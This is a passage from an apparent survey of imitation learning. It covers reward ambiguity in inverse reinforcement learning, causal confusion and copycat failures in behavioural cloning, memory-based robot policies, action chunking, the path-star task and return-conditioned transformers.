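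Behaviour also reveals only the average reward over the states that an action might lead to. Suppose a bus is late half the time. One passenger gets a reward of 10 when it is on time and 0 when it is late, and another gets the reverse. Both expect a reward of 5 from taking the bus, so if walking is worth 4 to each of them, both take the bus every day.

Any further ambiguity depends on the expert. An expert who always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best, so every reward with the same best actions fits the data. An expert who makes mistakes in the way Baker and colleagues assume, with a known β, reveals more, because serious mistakes are rarer than slight ones. How often the expert takes each action shows how much worse it is than the best one, leaving only the ambiguity from potential shaping and from averaging over next states. People who compare pairs of trajectories similarly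 reveal only the order if they are perfectly consistent. If they err more often when two trajectories are close in value, their error rates also show the size of the difference.

This ambiguity is mostly harmless if the goal is to find the best policy for the same environment, because the rewards that fit the data usually make the same actions best. Perfectly consistent comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain. The ambiguity can be serious in a new environment. If the two bus passengers move to a city where the buses are always on time, the first should take the bus and the second should walk. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an action has different effects in the new environment, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any expected value. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Data from several environments can reduce the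 ambiguity, much as the closed park did.

### When no behaviour helps

Everything above assumes that the observer knows how the expert plans. Skalse and colleagues note that people rarely fit the standard assumptions about planning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without any such assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p is any function that turns a reward into a policy. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, the person's actual policy. They also suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation would add no information about π.

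The paper's argument starts from the fact that every reward R fits the policy π, because some planner ignores R and outputs π regardless. Nobody would take such a planner seriously, and scientists usually rule out silly theories that fit their data by preferring simple ones. Most of the paper explains why simplicity isn't enough here.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an object. If a planner p and a reward R fit the policy π, applying p to R produces π, so π can't be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A program for π also needs only a few extra lines to produce an absurd pair that fits. One such pair is a planner that always follows π, with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does. Both are therefore close to the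 simplest pairs that fit, at least in any reasonable programming language. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't rule them out.

This part of the argument seems sound, but the sensible pair, the one that matches our judgement of what the person wants and where they go wrong, might be even simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't. They point out that human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for things, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and nobody has yet found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

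The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. These considerations show that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the conjecture depends on which is more complex. If the brain contains something like a planner and something like a set of goals, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may well contain both. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because they include that program and add to it.

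*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a follow-up to the paper, supports the conjecture with a simpler argument, that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does because behaviour alone doesn't determine which choices were mistakes. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how much more information they contain. The difference may be little more than a label for which part is which if the program already has separate parts for goals and planning, but it could be large if human minds don't divide up so neatly.

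Another part of the argument doesn't need the conjecture. The moves of a chess player who wants to win and plays well equally fit a player who wants to lose but is so bad at it that she always picks the move least likely to lose. In general, if a planner and reward (p, R) fit the behaviour, so do (−p, −R), where −p does with any reward what p would do with its opposite. A program that picks the lowest-scoring move can be as short as one that picks the highest-scoring move, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

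*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, another follow-up, gives a good answer to the objection that this would undermine science as well, since any physical theory can be rewritten with two minus signs that cancel out. When two theories make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, but we can use either one for prediction. The choice does matter with preferences, because someone may want to use R for more than prediction. For example, a chess coach who gets the sign of R wrong will help the player to lose.

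The ambiguity is harmless for a clone that only copies the expert, because every pair that fits gives the same action in every state. It becomes a problem when the model is supposed to do better than the expert, since that requires identifying which of the expert's actions were mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Even a weak assumption, such as that people's choices tend to serve their goals better than random choices would, rules out the chess player who is trying to lose. The planner that grabs immediate rewards serves its odd goal perfectly, so the observer needs further assumptions to rule it out. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that we already share such assumptions.

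Evidence about the expert's internal calculations can also help reveal its strategy. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Different calculations lead to the same call, so an observer with a record of her calculation could tell which one she made, provided they knew what each step referred to.

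## Missing history: giving the model the past

A cup of coffee looks the same after one spoonful of sugar as after two. Anyone making it has to remember the count, and so does a clone. Each spoonful was in view when it went in, so the model can recover the count if it keeps its earlier observations. A history-conditioned policy takes the last k observations as input along with the present one, oₜ:

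π(aₜ | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ₋₁, oₜ).

Some versions also include past actions. In the courier's building, a history that covers the whole round distinguishes her three lift rides, so each input has a single correct action. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues then applies with the history in place of the state, so enough recordings should bring the clone's reward close to the expert's.

In practice, adding the past has often made clones worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reprints results that Wang and colleagues obtained in a driving simulator. A clone that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better on recordings not used in training. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.83, compared with 0.99 for a clone without the path. But when it drove, it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other clone.

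### An effect mistaken for a cause

De Haan and colleagues explain such results with the example of a brake light. Two clones learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other sees the same images with the dashboard masked.

Suppose the driver brakes for a pedestrian and keeps braking for 30 frames. The light is off in the first frame and on in the other 29. The rule "brake if the light is on" is right in 29 of the 30 frames, and it is much easier to learn than recognising a pedestrian. But when a clone that learned this rule drives towards a pedestrian, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the clone doesn't brake and the light stays off. The clone with the masked dashboard does brake, because it had to learn about pedestrians.

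The brake light shows the driver's previous action, so even a single frame contains some history. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the light predicts the next action well. Once the clone is driving, the light depends on the clone's own actions and gives no information about what the expert would do. The clone has mistaken an effect of braking for a cause, an error called causal confusion.

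De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to the input in several simple games and control tasks. Clones then needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, the clone given the previous action had a lower error on held-out recordings but played worse.

Their remedy is to intervene, much as one could switch on the brake light by hand to see whether the driver brakes. They train one network to act under every possible choice of which inputs to ignore. They then test some of these choices in the environment, or ask the expert about situations where the choices lead to different actions, and keep the choice that works best. There are 2ⁿ choices for n inputs, and each input has to mean something on its own, like a brake light rather than a single pixel.

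### The copycat problem

A clone can usually infer what the driver just did from two consecutive frames, even without seeing a brake light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) focus on this case in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They describe a copycat problem, in which the clone predicts the next action from the previous one instead of from the situation. They expect it wherever the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observations reveal the previous action.

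Suppose that in a 100-frame recording, a driver brakes at a red light for the first 50 frames, then accelerates for the other 50 once the light is green. Repeating the previous action is right in every frame but one. A copycat clone that gives repetition a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of about 0.06 per frame. A clone that relies on the light but misjudges it in 5% of frames has a loss of at least 0.20. The copycat has the lower loss, but if it always takes the most probable action, it never sets off. The other clone would set off within a frame or two of the green light, though rather jerkily.

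A clone that read the light perfectly would have zero loss, so the copycat is a solution that training finds easily but not the best one. It therefore doesn't contradict the guarantee from Foster and colleagues, which assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss.

Wen and colleagues tested whether clones controlling six simulated bodies tended to repeat their own earlier actions. The clones received the joint positions from the last two frames, but not the joint speeds. The researchers then used a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. Its error was 3 to 38 times lower on the clones' runs than on the experts', so the clones repeated themselves far more than the experts did. Some clones controlling a simulated runner never started to move.

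Wen and colleagues delete only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't share. The two actions are usually similar, so deleting everything about the previous one would also delete information the clone needs to predict the next. While the clone learns, a second network tries to guess the previous action from the clone's internal features, with the next action given as a hint. Training rewards the clone for making that guess fail. Combined with a general limit on how much information the features can carry, this raised a walking figure's score from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. Even without this method, clones that saw two frames beat clones that saw one in five of the six tasks, so the past helped despite the copying. The gains in tests with camera images were not significant.

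*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) treats the whole family of failures as an ongoing risk. According to the paper, each instance has needed either its own fix or burdensome help from the expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works for another.

### Making the clone recall its own actions

Diffusion policies seem to have the opposite problem. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on simulated robot arms. Clones trained by regression were more predictable from their own past actions than the expert was, as Wen and colleagues had found. Diffusion policies were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert, even though they received 16 past observations.

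Their remedy, past-token prediction, therefore takes the opposite approach to Wen and colleagues' method. The network must predict the actions it took over the past k steps as well as the ones it will take next. Predicting past actions is useful because it forces the network to extract them from the earlier images. The predictions also provide a check when the robot acts. It samples several candidate sequences and carries out the one whose past actions best match those it really took, which raised the success rate on difficult tasks by about 5 points.

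In one simulated task, a robot arm picks up a block, moves it to the centre of the table and returns it to where it started. A diffusion policy with plain history succeeded 20% of the time, and past-token prediction raised this to 98%. On four tasks with real robots, such as transferring exactly two scoops, the average success rate with past-token prediction was 70%, compared with 15% for a policy without history. The policy with plain history scored close to zero on three of the four.

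Regression policies with plain history and no past-token prediction, however, succeeded 100% of the time on the block task and 89% on another memory task, where the diffusion policy succeeded only 3% of the time. The past observations evidently contained the information the clones needed, in a form that regression, an older method, could use.

### Too few histories

In *BPP* (Big Picture Policies), Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) offer a different diagnosis. They built three simulated tasks that cannot be done from the current image alone. In the first, the robot has to put exactly two lemons in a bowl and then press a button. The lemons become invisible when they touch the bowl, and the table starts with six to ten, so neither the bowl nor the table shows how many the robot has moved. In the second, it enters the password 1112134 on buttons whose positions change every time. After a 1,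 the next digit could be 1, 2 or 3. In the third, it can see the four-digit password it has to enter, but at least one digit occurs twice, so it has to keep track of its place.

All the clones were diffusion policies. One saw only the current image, one also saw four or five earlier images at regular intervals, and an "oracle" received the hidden count directly. The clone with plain history did much worse than the oracle but didn't fail completely. On the fixed password, it entered 56% of the digits correctly.

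Mark and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the demonstrations' poor coverage of possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If each of five past images could show any of ten situations, there would be 100,000 histories, and a few hundred demonstrations would include only a small fraction of them. The people giving the demonstrations also seldom fumble, so the data contain few examples of the fumbles a clone often makes.

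Suppose everyone in the coffee recordings gets the sugar into the cup at the first attempt. Two trips from the jar to the cup then always mean two spoonfuls, so a clone can learn to count trips. If it then spills a spoonful, it will still stop after two trips, with one spoonful in the cup, because no recording showed it that trips and spoonfuls can differ.

Mark and colleagues tested whether extra instruction would help. As the clone learned the fixed password, they also trained its network to output the number of buttons pressed so far. Its count became more accurate on held-out expert recordings, but on the clone's own runs the accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, not far above the 14% expected from guessing among seven counts. Its score on the task fell from 56% to 19%.

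The instruction didn't help, perhaps because it used the same recordings, in which counting trips and counting spoonfuls both give the right answer. It is less clear why it did so much harm. Mark and colleagues think it made the network rely more heavily on features that predict the count only in the recordings. This was one form of instruction on one task, so other training objectives might still work. But the result does show that a clone can remember well on the expert's recordings and badly on its own runs.

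Results also depended on how many future actions the clone predicted at once, a technique called action chunking that the next section explains. On the fixed password, a network trained to predict 10 actions made 7.2 times as many errors about the count on its own runs as on the expert's. With 50 actions, the factor was 2.9. Shorter predictions greatly lowered the score of the clone with plain history but hardly affected the oracle. A clone that learned to predict 50 actions but carried out only 10 before predicting again still did much better than one that learned to predict 10, so at least part of the benefit comes from what the network learns rather than from carrying out longer sequences.

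### Keeping only the moments that matter

Big Picture Policies reduce the number of histories by discarding most of each one. About once a second, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robot has just picked up a mug. If the answer changes from no to yes, the system stores that image as a keyframe. The policy then receives the current image and the keyframes, so a run with three failed grasps and a run with none can give the policy nearly the same input. The answers take three to five seconds, so training leaves out any keyframe less than three seconds old to get the policy used to the delay.

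The method did best on all four tasks with a real robot:

| Task | Current image only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Big Picture Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in one of six drawers | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap the mug in a coffee machine for another | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Unstack three pieces and restack them in the same order | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
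| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

The figures for the stacking task show how much of the task the robot completed on average. Big Picture Policies and past-token prediction each finished the whole task in only 2 of 18 attempts.

Mark and colleagues have a good explanation for why past-token prediction helped with the mugs but not the drawers. A robot arm pulls away from a drawer the same way whether the drawer was empty or the robot failed to grasp the key, so the robot can't tell which happened by recalling the movement.

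The main limitation is that a person has to write a question for each task, which requires already knowing what the clone needs to remember. In the marshmallow task, the vision-language model is told to answer yes if the gripper is open above the red bowl and was closed before. Taken literally, this counts a trip to the bowl even if the gripper was empty. The policy also receives the stored image, but some of its failures still occurred because the vision-language model counted an empty trip and the robot pressed the button too early.

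Other methods leave more of the selection to training. In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) use vision-language models only during training, to mark the important parts of past images, and train a small network to carry that information forward. This method is faster in use and outperformed keyframe selection in their tests, but people still write the questions. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) describes a policy that stores everything and learns to retrieve the most relevant parts, using questions and answers that a vision-language model generates.

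*Gated Memory Policy* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns when to use memory without asking any questions. It trains one policy with memory and one without, then compares their errors on held-out recordings. A switch learns to turn memory on wherever it clearly lowers the error. This worked well in the paper's tests, but a copycat also has a low error on held-out recordings, so the comparison could in principle turn memory on for the wrong reason.

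Jacobson and Xue (2026), in *Zero-shot Imitation Learning by Latent Topology Mapping*, find the important moments from the demonstrations themselves. Their program looks for "hubs", where different trajectories meet or separate, and describes the past as the sequence of hubs visited. In a maze, this sequence can show whether the agent picked up the right key before it reached a locked door. Their agent completed 55% of routes that no demonstration had shown from start to finish, compared with 6% for the best alternative. This approach needs demonstrations that cross, which many records of a single task may not offer.

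### Two minutes of history

*WorldToken* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) gets good results from a far longer history without selecting any moments. Its network compresses the camera images, the arm's position and the task at each time step into a single list of numbers, called a world token. A transformer reads these tokens in order, and a diffusion model produces the next actions. Keeping 50 tokens per step instead of one raised success on a set of kitchen tasks by at most 6.4 points and required 55 times as much computation in the transformer.

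One test of the policy's memory used three coloured blocks in a row. The robot has to swap blocks in a fixed sequence until they reach the target order, pressing a button after each swap, and the current image doesn't show which swap comes next. With a history of 608 steps, or about 146 seconds, the policy succeeded in 95 of 100 episodes. When the same policy was given only the last 32 steps, it succeeded in 28, and 24 of those needed just one swap.

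Part of this drop may come from removing history that the policy had learned to rely on. On the kitchen tasks, policies trained with ten steps of history succeeded 28% of the time when given only the latest step, compared with 47% for policies trained with a single step.

The block policy also coped with histories that were not in its demonstrations. No demonstration contained more than five swaps, but when episodes didn't end at the first success, one run continued for 31 correct swaps. Four other runs, out of nine, also followed the sequence after their earliest observations had dropped out of the history.

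### Why the results conflict

Length is probably a poor measure of how many histories a clone has to learn, which would explain why 608 steps can work even if longer histories are exponentially harder to cover. All the block demonstrations follow one repeating cycle of swaps from five possible starting orders, so there are few different pasts to tell apart. The mug demonstrations vary more because they came from five people with their own habits and speeds. Real cameras and motors add further variation, which Mark and colleagues suspect is why plain history did worse on real robots than in simulation.

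This doesn't explain the result on the marshmallow task, where a single person recorded all 250 demonstrations and the policy with plain history still succeeded only 25% of the time. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, adapted the same task to their own robot and achieved high success with plain history and just 100 demonstrations. They point to the different robots and surroundings to explain the gap. Their policy also received a denser history of 92 consecutive observations, while Mark and colleagues' policy received four past images, three seconds apart. It may be hard to tell from such sparse images whether any marshmallows fell.

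The choice of network matters too. Agarwal and colleagues compared three designs, and the one that Torne and colleagues had used often failed completely, even when it was enlarged. This may explain much of why plain history did poorly in Torne and colleagues' tests, and it fits the success of their regression policies. Agarwal and colleagues also found that past-token prediction alone had no clear benefit. Some of the improvement seems to come from another part of the recipe, which trains the image-processing part of the network with a short history and then keeps it fixed. Mark and colleagues found that keeping this part fixed lowered the password score from 56% to 44%, though they did this without past-token prediction and started from a network that had seen only single images.

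Agarwal and colleagues question whether policies with a long history fail because of poor memory. In one of their tasks, a robot pushes a block to the centre and then back to the side it came from. With only 24 demonstrations, these policies often failed to push the block properly, but those that got it to either side usually chose the correct one. This evidence is useful, but it covers only the runs in which the robot finished pushing, which probably stayed closest to the demonstrations. Even a clone with poor coverage should remember the starting side in those runs.

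More data helped in both groups' experiments, as the coverage diagnosis predicts. The gap between short and long histories shrank as Agarwal and colleagues added demonstrations, and on the mug task, plain history matched Big Picture Policies with enough data. A better network can evidently reduce how much data is needed. Dashora and colleagues are less optimistic about adding data. In their toy task, an agent sees its goal once, at a random moment, and must remember it until the end. The agent succeeded less often as episodes grew longer, and adding demonstrations seemed to stop helping after a point.

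The pattern seen in the driving simulator also appears in newer systems. On the kitchen tasks, the WorldToken policy predicted the expert's actions more accurately as its history grew from one step to ten, but its success rate peaked at about 51% with five steps and fell to 48% with ten. Agarwal and colleagues reduced a similar drop in performance by training a single policy on histories of many lengths. When there were few demonstrations, long-history policies trained this way performed as well as the best short-history policy.

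## Predicting several future actions instead of one

A recorded trajectory also shows what the expert did next. A single frame of steering may not reveal which side of a pillar a driver has chosen, but the next second of steering does. Ordinary cloning makes little use of this evidence because it trains the model to predict one action at a time. Action chunking trains the model to predict the next k actions together:

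π(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | oₜ).

To act, the clone predicts a chunk of k actions, carries out the first h without using new observations, and then predicts another chunk. The number h can be anything from 1 to k.

Suppose an expert enters codes on a keypad that has no display. In half the recordings the code is 33333333, and in the other half it is 77777777. A clone that predicts one digit at a time chooses between 3 and 7 independently at every step, so the chance that the seven later digits all match the first is (1/2)⁷, or 1/128. If it predicts and enters four digits at a time, each chunk is all 3s or all 7s, and the two chunks match half the time. With chunks of eight, it always enters one of the two codes.

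This calculation assumes that the state never reveals the choice. If the keypad displayed the last digit entered, a clone that predicted single digits would only have to choose once. In most robot tasks, the state reveals the choice at some points but not at others. A cart heading straight for a pillar could pass it on either side, but once the cart is well to the left, its position shows which side to take.

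Long chunks make the clone slow to react. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, note that leading systems execute up to a second of movement between predictions. If something falls in the robot's way just after a chunk starts, the robot won't respond until the next one.

*Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the trade-off with a robot that has to catch a moving trolley after training on both left-handed and right-handed demonstrators. With long chunks, the robot reaches for where the trolley used to be. If it predicts again at every step, it follows the trolley but jitters between the two styles. The paper's analysis finds that the best chunk length depends on the task, with longer chunks doing better when the expert's choices persist and the environment is predictable, and shorter ones doing better when recent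 events matter more.

Their own method also predicts again at every step, but it samples many chunks each time. It favours chunks that agree with the previous one and that a well-trained policy is more likely to produce than a poorly trained one. This gave two existing policies a relative performance improvement of more than 32%.

### Why chunks help

Zeng and colleagues tested whether chunks help because the expert remembers things that the clone doesn't. In one simulated task, a robot has to insert a table leg and screw it in. The clones saw two frames and predicted 15 actions, then executed between 1 and 15 of them. Executing six worked best when the clones learned from human demonstrations, but executing one worked best when they learned from a program that used only information available to them. When the researchers gave the program some human habits, such as pauses of a hidden length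 and repeated attempts to line up the leg, executing several actions again worked better than executing one.

The failures fit this explanation. Clones that executed few actions at a time often kept lining up the leg without ever inserting it, because the two frames they saw didn't show how many attempts they had made. In a simulated kitchen, a robot reached for the light switch, changed course towards a knob and crashed.

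A longer history reduced the need for chunks, as expected if missing history is the problem. With 16 or 20 frames of history, clones of the human demonstrators did best when they executed only one or two actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with human habits, the best clone with a long history executed fewer than four actions at a time and succeeded 93.2% of the time. The best clone with two frames executed six and succeeded 90.6% of the time.

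Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, question whether chunks need to keep the clone's choices consistent. They tested delayed policies, which choose a single action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy would do no better on the keypad than an ordinary clone, since it also chooses each digit afresh. The table gives success rates on some of their simulated tasks, all with human demonstrations:

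| Task | One action, current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay did about as well as chunks or better, so consistent choices can't be the main benefit of chunks there. Lazzati and colleagues also report that their clones rarely had several distinct actions to choose from, so the coin tosses in the keypad example are unusual.

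A delay can still make up for some missing history. Suppose the expert always pauses for ten steps after gripping a drawer handle, then pulls. The current image looks the same throughout the pause, so an ordinary clone can only guess when to pull. A clone that sees the image from ten steps ago can wait while that image shows the arm approaching the handle, and pull once it shows the arm gripping it.

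On the Tool Hang task, a fixed delay did much worse than chunks, but choosing a delay at random for each action did almost as well as chunks. Lazzati and colleagues explain this by comparing a chunked policy to an ensemble, a group of models whose separate errors partly cancel out. The policy learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the previous one, and so on, and uses all of these predictions when it acts. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because when the robot averaged the predictions, as ensembles usually do, it succeeded on Tool Hang only 42.2% of the time.

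Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, ruled out a shortage of data as a possible cause. They wrote programs that move a simulated robot arm much as people do, with smooth paths, varied plans and occasional mistakes, and trained clones on an endless supply of new demonstrations. Clones that predicted one action at a time still failed almost completely on two tasks where predicting chunks of 25 actions worked. When the programs were changed to draw a new plan at every step, so that there was no lasting plan for the clone to miss, the gap between the two methods shrank but didn't close.

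This seems to conflict with the finding that single actions work best when the expert hides nothing, but the clones were trained differently. Zeng and colleagues' clones learned to predict 15 actions even when they executed only one, while Park and Levine's single-action clones learned to predict only one. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from what the network learns in training, as the chunk-length experiment with Big Picture Policies also suggested.

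The two groups disagree more directly about the value of giving the clone past states or images. In Park and Levine's tests, giving the clone the previous 24 states lowered its prediction error but made it perform worse, even with unlimited data. More demonstrations may not help if they still leave out the situations that the clone's own errors create. On some tasks, Zeng and colleagues used a network with a separate pathway for older images, and sometimes blanked out recent images during training so that the clone couldn't rely on them alone. This may have helped, though a simpler network was enough on their other tasks.

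### When chunking limits error

Chunks could also help by limiting compounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential blow-up applies to smooth clones that choose one action at a time. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) prove that executing long enough chunks avoids this blow-up if the environment is stable without feedback. Stable here means that if two runs start in slightly different states and receive the same actions, the gap between them after t steps is at most Cρᵗ times the initial gap, where C is a constant and ρ is less than 1.

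Suppose the environment halves any deviation from the expert's path at each step. The clone has little data off the path, so when it is off by x, it makes a faulty correction that adds 1.5x. If it does this at every step, the deviation doubles each time and is 1,024 times as large after ten steps. Now suppose the clone predicts chunks of four actions, and only the first action in each chunk contains the faulty correction. The deviation goes from x to 2x, then x, 0.5x and 0.25x, so each chunk reduces it to a quarter of its earlier size.

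Zhang and colleagues' theorem bounds the clone's error over a whole run by a constant times its error on the expert's data, however long the task is. The chunks needn't be very long, since the required length grows only with the logarithm of constants such as C. The guarantee requires the clone to execute the chunk. Predicting many actions and carrying out only the first doesn't avoid the worst case.

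Chunking can be harmful when the environment is unstable, and it failed badly in a test with a simulated running animal. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues propose adding small random disturbances to some of the expert's movements during recording, while logging the actions the expert intended. The clone then learns how the expert recovers from the disturbances.

Lazzati and colleagues prove a bound for environments that never enlarge a deviation but may not shrink it. The worst-case growth in error over H steps falls from about 2ᴴ for single actions to about (k+1)^(H/k) for chunks of k actions. With H = 100 and k = 50, it falls from about 10³⁰ to 2,601. A delayed policy has the same bound, because the benefit comes from using an observation made before the latest errors built up. But this only works if the clone can accurately predict the expert's actions k steps ahead, which is often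 unrealistic for 50 steps.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, checked how often simulated robots are in stable situations. In twelve manipulation tasks, Goyal slightly altered one action, replayed the rest of the sequence and measured whether the deviation grew. Most results were too small or uncertain to classify, but among the rest, growth was more common than decay. Letting the clone predict again at every step rarely turned growth into clear decay. The theorem allows a deviation to grow at first as long as it eventually shrinks, and Goyal found that most of the growth came early, so these results don't refute it. But they make stability a doubtful explanation for the success of chunks in these tasks.

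### The path-star task

Training on one step at a time can also cause a model to miss a plan even when the input contains everything it needs. Bachmann and Nagarajan show this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) with a puzzle called the path-star task. Several arms of equal length lead away from a starting node, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal.

Suppose the arms are 5→12→31→8 and 5→20→17→44. The prompt lists the six links in random order, followed by the start (5) and the goal (44). The correct answer is 5, 20, 17, 44.

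During training, the model predicts each node with the correct earlier nodes in its input, a practice called teacher forcing. This makes most of the answer trivial, because the model can predict 17 by finding the link that begins with 20, and then 44 by finding the link that begins with 17. Only the first choice, between 20 and 12, requires working out which arm leads to 44.

Once a model has learned to follow links, its loss is zero on every node after the first. If it guesses the first node, its loss there is about 0.69. To do better, it has to trace the arm backwards, from 44 to 17 to 20. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is hard to learn from the first node alone, because one wrong lookup ruins the result and getting part of the chain right earns no reward. With ten possible operations per lookup, a chain of five lookups would have 100,000 combinations, only one of which would work.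 The later nodes could have helped the model learn the chain piece by piece, but it already predicts them perfectly by following links, so they provide no further training signal.

In the experiments, models trained on 200,000 graphs fitted the training data perfectly but chose the right arm on new graphs about as often as chance, 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five. This happened with both transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network. When given a random first node, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. As with the copycat problem, the models had learned an easy shortcut instead of the best policy.

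Writing the answer backwards made the task easy. Only one link leads into 44 and only one into 17, so every step is a simple lookup. The researchers also tried hiding the earlier nodes of the answer during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. This was often too hard to learn, but the model solved some of the smaller graphs. In the case they examined closely, it learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it was working backwards from the goal.

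*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) shows that the format of the puzzle causes part of the difficulty. If the prompt gives the start and goal first and then lists the links of each arm in order, ordinary next-token training succeeds every time with two to five arms. With the links shuffled, training fails even when the model has to predict only the first node, and so has no later nodes to predict by a shortcut. This is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument, since such a model also gets no help from the later nodes. But it shows that the difficulty depends on how hard the arms are to piece together, as well as on teacher forcing.

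### Training a model to look ahead

Since 2024, researchers have found several ways to make the later nodes useful again. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) change only the training data. In some examples, they copy a later part of the path and insert it between special markers before the first decision. In the puzzle above, the training text might become 5, [17], 20, 17, 44. The model hasn't seen 20 yet, so it can't find 17 by following a link from the previous node, but it can look for the link that leads to the goal. It then needs one more lookup to find 20.

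Inserting subgoal nodes into the training examples raised accuracy on five-node paths from chance to 100%, even with 20 arms. The model didn't need to write these nodes at test time, so training had improved its ordinary predictions. With two arms of ten nodes, accuracy stayed near 50% in ordinary use. It rose to 91% when the model wrote its own subgoal first, but only if the subgoals in training had varied in position and length.

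Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, train a network with extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead. After training, they use only the next-token output, which is like predicting a chunk of actions and executing only the first. Adding one extra output raised accuracy on a two-arm puzzle from 50% to 100%.

A proof for a simplified network with two layers and paths of three nodes shows how this works. The extra output has to predict the goal, which is already in the prompt, so the first layer quickly learns to pick it out. The second layer then only has to find the node that links to it. With ordinary training, both layers have to learn their parts from the same signal, and neither part is useful without the other.

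Predicting several tokens has benefits beyond removing the shortcut. Huang and colleagues also tested a puzzle in which every node branches, so the model can't simply follow links. Ordinary training made progress there, but predicting several tokens usually did better, especially with little data or a small network. On logic problems that require assigning values to true-or-false variables, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

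Predicting more tokens isn't always enough. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens failed on path-star graphs with five arms of five nodes, while a model trained to predict the order in which tokens would appear solved them perfectly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a network that learns to predict its own next internal state solved close to 100% of every kind of path-star graph tested. The same paper reports that methods with extra token predictions made models worse at predicting the next token, so training a model to predict further ahead can reduce its performance on ordinary text.

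### Choosing a trajectory by its return

Some models learn from whole trajectories and use the outcome to select which behaviour to copy. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict the expert's action from the past states and actions and the return, which is the total reward from the present step to the end of the episode. When the model acts, the user enters a high target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. If the recordings mix good and bad strategies, the return can help to tell them apart.

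The Trajectory Transformer, which Janner, Li and Levine introduced in the same year, predicts states, actions and rewards as one long sequence. To imitate the demonstrations, it searches for a likely continuation and takes the first action in it. It can also search for continuations with a high predicted reward, in order to do better than the demonstrations.

Selecting for a high return can select luck instead of skill. Suppose a man spends his pocket money each week on either a bond that always pays €5 or a lottery ticket that pays €10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. He chooses each half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of action a given return R is

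P(a|s,R) ∝ P(R|s,a) π(a|s).

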